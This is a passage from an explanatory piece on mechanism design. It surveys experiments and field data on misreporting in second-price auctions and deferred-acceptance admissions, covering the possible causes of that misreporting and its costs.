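*Information Impact and Allocation Rules in Auctions with Affiliated Private Values* (Levin, Kagel and Harstad, 1987) compared second-price auctions with English auctions, in which the price rises until one bidder is left. In both formats, a bidder's dominant strategy is to bid up to their own value, so prices should be the same. Prices in the English auctions soon settled at the predicted level, but prices in the second-price auctions averaged 11% above it. Only two groups played each format. In a 1993 experiment by Kagel and Levin, 62% of second-price bids were above the bidder's value, 30% were within five cents of it and 8% were below.

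The auctions became more efficient as these bidders gained experience, even though the bidders did not become more truthful. *Efficiency in Second-Price Auctions* re-examines the 1993 data and finds that people overbid as often in later rounds as in earlier ones, but by more similar amounts. Suppose two bidders have values of 10 and 9. If both bid 2 too much, the first bidder still wins and pays 11. If only the second bidder does so, the second bidder wins and pays 10. Differences between the errors therefore hurt a designer who wants the item to go to whoever values it most. The seller earns more than the truthful price of 9 in both cases.

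*Participation, selection and indicative bidding in auctions with costly entry* (2026) also reports overbidding, at rates of 17%, 29% and 29% in three versions of a second-price auction with a high entry cost. The rates did not differ significantly between versions, and overbidding did not explain why some versions raised more revenue than others.

### Honesty that is easy to recognise

In 2017 the economist Shengwu Li proposed an explanation for the gap between the two formats. A strategy is obviously dominant if, at any point where an agent might first depart from it, the best possible result of departing is no better than the worst possible result of keeping to it. Suppose the price in an English auction has reached 50 and a bidder's value is 70. Quitting gives 0 for certain, and staying in until 70 gives at least 0. In a sealed second-price auction, bidding 70 may give 0, but bidding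 80 could give a surplus of nearly 70 if the others bid almost nothing. To see that bidding 80 is never better, the bidder has to compare the two bids for each combination of bids the others might make.

Shengwu Li tested the idea on 144 students in groups of four. Eighteen groups played sealed second-price auctions and 18 played auctions with a rising price. In another game, each player had a random priority score and the group divided four cash prizes in order of priority. In some groups, the players all submitted ranked lists of the prizes at the same time, and in others they took turns picking. A later version of this game had 404 students, a single round and prizes up to twelve times as large.

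| Game | Measure of error | Sealed bids or lists | Rising price or taking turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auction, rounds 1–5 | Average gap between second-highest bid and second-highest value | $8.04 | $3.19 |
| Auction, rounds 6–10 | Same | $4.99 | $1.77 |
| Prizes, ten rounds | Games that missed the outcome of honest play | 36% | 7% |
| Prizes, one round, higher stakes | Same | 40% | 8% |

The auction errors were large compared with the winner's expected profit, which was only about $4 if everybody bid honestly. In the single-round game, a third of the players who submitted lists failed to rank four sums of money from largest to smallest, and they lost an average of $2.30 each as a result.

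Later work confirmed the difference between the auctions but cast doubt on the reason for it. *Why people fail to see their dominant strategy in strategy-proof auctions*, by Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch, describes their earlier experiment comparing the same two formats and three intermediate ones. Bids became more truthful when bidders watched a rising price after submitting a sealed bid, and more truthful still when they could see others drop out. Letting bidders decide as the price rose made no significant difference, although this is the step that should make it obvious that truthful bidding is best.

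Designers can't always use a format that makes honesty obviously dominant. No mechanism that guarantees a stable matching, the goal of many admissions systems, can do so, and the lottery of Nissim and colleagues doesn't either. In the two-price example, an honest high-value buyer may end up with a surplus of 0.2 and a dishonest one with 0.7, so buyers have to work out or trust that honesty is better on average.

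### Ranked lists for places at university

Many admissions systems use deferred acceptance. Each applicant submits a ranked list and applies to the first program on it. Each program provisionally keeps the applicants with the highest priority, up to its capacity, and rejects the others, who apply to the next program on their lists. This continues until there are no more rejections. A program can still drop an applicant it has provisionally kept, so nobody loses a place by trying for a favourite first. Submitting one's true ranking is a dominant strategy, provided the system doesn't limit the length of the list.

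Researchers usually can't tell whether real applicants rank programs truthfully. But in some countries, applicants can list the same program twice, once with funding and once without. An applicant who ranks the unfunded place above the funded one, or lists only the unfunded one, is almost certainly misreporting.

In *"Strategic" Behavior in a Strategy-proof Environment*, Hassidim, Romm and Shorrer studied applicants to graduate programs in psychology in Israel in 2014 and 2015. They looked for lists that did not rank a program's funded place above its unfunded one, although the funding came with no conditions. The organisers had told applicants in every email that a false list could only hurt them. Of the 704 lists in which this misreport was possible, 137 (19.5%) contained it. Some applicants might have had a hidden reason to avoid funding, but a general reason of that kind would not explain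 why 24 of the 289 lists with several programs offering both kinds of place put the funded place first for one program and not for another.

Shorrer and Sóvágó (2018), in *Obvious Mistakes in a Strategically Simple College Admissions Environment*, examined 525,275 application lists submitted across Hungary between 2009 and 2014 and found that 11.1% needlessly gave up a chance of a tuition waiver. The true rate of misreporting must be higher, because only lists with at least one unfunded place can reveal this mistake. Of those lists, 27% contained it.

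Rees-Jones surveyed American medical students who had just used a version of deferred acceptance to find their first hospital posts. According to Hassidim and colleagues, 17% of the 579 respondents said that their list did not show their true order of preference, though only 5% gave strategic reasons. Such answers are unreliable, since only 29 of the 53 respondents who had misreported their preferences in the Israeli follow-up survey admitted it.

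Rees-Jones and Skowronek (2018), in *An Experimental Investigation of Preference Misrepresentation in the Residency Match*, gave 1,714 students a matching task with known preferences, days after the students submitted their real lists. The students ranked five imaginary hospitals that paid gift cards worth between $7.50 and $50, and anyone left without a place got $5. Every hospital might accept any student, so a false list always lowered expected earnings, but 23.3% of students submitted one. About two-thirds of these students listed all five hospitals but in the wrong order, and most of the others left some out.

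Rates of exact honesty can be much lower. In *Experimental School Choice with Parents* (2026), only 26% of parents under deferred acceptance submitted exactly the ranking that the experimenters had assigned them, and students did about the same. *School Choice with Appeals* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,022 participants in which the share of exactly truthful lists rose from 28% to 39% when participants could appeal against their assignment. The experiment also included a mechanism in which truthful reporting is not a dominant strategy, and appeals had less scope to change reports under deferred acceptance.

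### Which false lists made a difference

Submitting a false preference list often has no consequences. *Allocating Students to Schools* (2025), a review, points out that an applicant who leaves out a school that would have rejected them anyway gets the same result. Truthful reporting is still a dominant strategy, but only weakly.

In Israel, 3 to 10 of the 130 applicants who misreported lost funding because of it. The 130 exclude the earlier lists of people who applied twice. In Hungary, *Dominated Choices in a Strategically Simple College Admissions Environment* (Shorrer and Sóvágó, 2023) found that 12.3% to 18.7% of the false lists had consequences, with an average cost of $6,600. The lower figure counts applicants who paid for a place they could have had free. The higher figure also counts applicants who qualified for a waiver they had passed up but got into a program they had ranked higher,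 which they may or may not have preferred. About 1.4% to 2% of all Hungarian lists were both false and costly.

Artemov, Che and He (2017), in *Strategic 'Mistakes'*, report the same pattern in Australian university admissions. A non-negligible share of applicants played dominated strategies, but most of these mistakes did not affect the applicant's result. They also show that, as a market grows, the outcome becomes stable even if people make such mistakes, meaning that no applicant misses out on a program they prefer while it admits someone with lower priority.

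In the American experiment, students who submitted false lists earned $18.20 on average, and the others earned $22.80. Part of the difference arises because students with low test scores, which the experimenters assigned at random, both earned less and misreported more. But students with false lists earned less on average at every score level. The experiment can't show how misreports affect other people, because the competing applicants were simulated.

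Shorrer and Sóvágó measured that wider effect in Hungary. They corrected 2,013 lists with mistakes that were certainly costly and worked out who would lose a place as a direct result. Of these people, 663 had got into university only because somebody else had passed up a waiver, and another 1,350 had got a place they ranked higher. Many poorer applicants list only funded places, so a waiver that a richer applicant passes up can let in someone who would otherwise not have gone to university. If the government wants to fill universities or help poorer students, these mistakes served its objective. In Israel, the three applicants who certainly lost funding did not displace anybody.

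### Why people misreport

Misunderstanding explains only some of the misreporting. In the American experiment, students were about 3 percentage points more likely to report truthfully for each standard deviation increase in their score on a logical reasoning test. Those who had taken advice from the matching program's website were 12 points more likely to submit a true list. Advice from other students made no difference once Rees-Jones and Skowronek controlled for other factors. About 88% of participants in the 2026 experiment with parents passed a quiz on the mechanism, but most of them still misreported.

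There is little evidence that people misreport because they distrust the organisers. In the American experiment, 97.3% of students trusted the matching program to run the procedure honestly. Only about 46 did not, too few to reveal a modest effect. Doubts about other students' honesty made no difference to misreporting. In Israel, only three of the applicants surveyed blamed misunderstanding or distrust for a misreport about funding. But admissions offices have little to gain from cheating. People have more reason to doubt a seller who has promised to turn away paying customers, and these studies don't cover that case.

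The best-supported explanation for these mistakes is that people leave out options they don't expect to get. Shorrer and Sóvágó (2024), in *Dominated choices under deferred acceptance mechanism*, conclude from a policy change in Hungary that these choices respond to incentives. In 2012 the government cut the number of funded places in business and economics from 4,900 to 250, and made smaller cuts in law and social sciences. Among applicants in their last year of school, the mistake rate in these fields rose from 5.5% in 2011 to 24.7% in 2013, while it barely changed elsewhere. Some applicants who wanted only funded places may have stopped applying to these fields, which would exaggerate the rise. Even under the most pessimistic assumption about these applicants, Shorrer and Sóvágó calculate that the cut raised the rate by 9.7 percentage points.

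Hassidim and colleagues also reanalysed the ranked lists from Shengwu Li's laboratory experiment and found that players with the lowest priority score were about 37 percentage points more likely to misreport than those with the highest. The scores were random, so differences in ability can't explain this. Many people are also too pessimistic about their chances; otherwise, fewer of the Hungarian applicants' mistakes would have hurt them. Those applicants submit their lists in February, before they take their final exams in May and June.

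This finding is a problem for mechanisms that rely on small incentives. In the lottery for 1,000 buyers with ε = 0.1 and q = 0.06, honesty is strictly dominant, but in the worst case lying lowers a high buyer's payoff by only 0.000125 on balance, about a ten-thousandth of the good's value to that buyer. If people misreport more when honesty matters less, the designer should want lying to lower the payoff by much more, which means running the commitment mechanism more often.

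People may also care about more than the place they get. Suppose an applicant values program A at 10 and program B at 8, is sure of getting B, and has a 5% chance of getting A. Listing A first raises the expected value of the applicant's placement by 0.1. But if being rejected by a first choice is as bad as losing 1 unit of value, listing A first also brings an expected loss of 0.95, so the applicant does better to leave A out. Deferred acceptance is then no longer truthful for this applicant, and the false list is not a mistake. Similarly, a truthful mechanism can stop being truthful for people who mind disclosure.

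*Loss aversion in strategy-proof school-choice mechanisms* (2022) defends this account and notes that, in experiments, the same people submit true or false lists depending on the score they are given. But pessimism about one's chances would produce the same pattern. Rees-Jones and Skowronek tried to test the role of expectations by asking half of their students beforehand where they expected to end up, and this had no effect on honesty. *Rankings-Dependent Preferences* (2023), which studies people who care how highly they ranked what they receive, describes a simplified experiment with very high rates of honesty and no sign that loss aversion causes misreports.

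### Errors that lean the same way

The bound on the damage from false reports holds even for the most harmful pattern of errors. Real errors are less harmful than that, but they aren't independent. Bidders in second-price auctions overbid about eight times as often as they underbid. Applicants tend to leave out selective programs. Before the Hungarian reform, mistakes were five times as common in applications to the most selective fifth of programs as in applications to the least selective fifth. Mistakes in Hungary were also more common among applicants with weaker grades, those from richer families and those living in the capital.

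A designer who assumes the lists are truthful will therefore underestimate demand for the most competitive programs. Shorrer and Sóvágó add that, where schools give priority to local children, the lists will make families seem to care more about distance than they do. Artemov and colleagues find that such mistakes undermine estimates of preferences that assume truthful lists, but not estimates that assume only that the outcome is stable.

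### A measured rate in the bound

If 23.3% of agents misreport, as in the American experiment, and Δ = 1, the bound of 2kΔ is 0.466 per agent, while the most any mechanism can lose may be 1. For the seller with 100,000 buyers and two prices, where each false report costs at most one unit, misreporting at this rate raises the bound from 0.017 to 0.25 per buyer, which is no better than choosing the price by coin toss.

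How much of this loss would occur depends on who misreports. Take a poll of 10,000 readers about two magazines, with 2,330 false answers:

- If all the false answers come from fans of the more popular magazine, they can hide a lead of 4,660 votes.
- If every reader misreports with the same probability of 23.3%, independently of the others, the errors shrink the reported lead by almost half but rarely reverse it. A true lead of 320 votes survives about 98% of the time.
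- If fans of one magazine misreport 28.6% of the time and fans of the other 14.0%, the errors hide a lead of about 2,500 votes.

The unequal rates in the last case are those of students in the second-lowest and second-highest tenths of test scores in the American experiment. A poll differs from a matching system, and readers of different magazines may not differ that much. But a difference this large between two groups causes more than half as much damage as the worst case, and collecting more reports doesn't reduce that damage as a share of the population.
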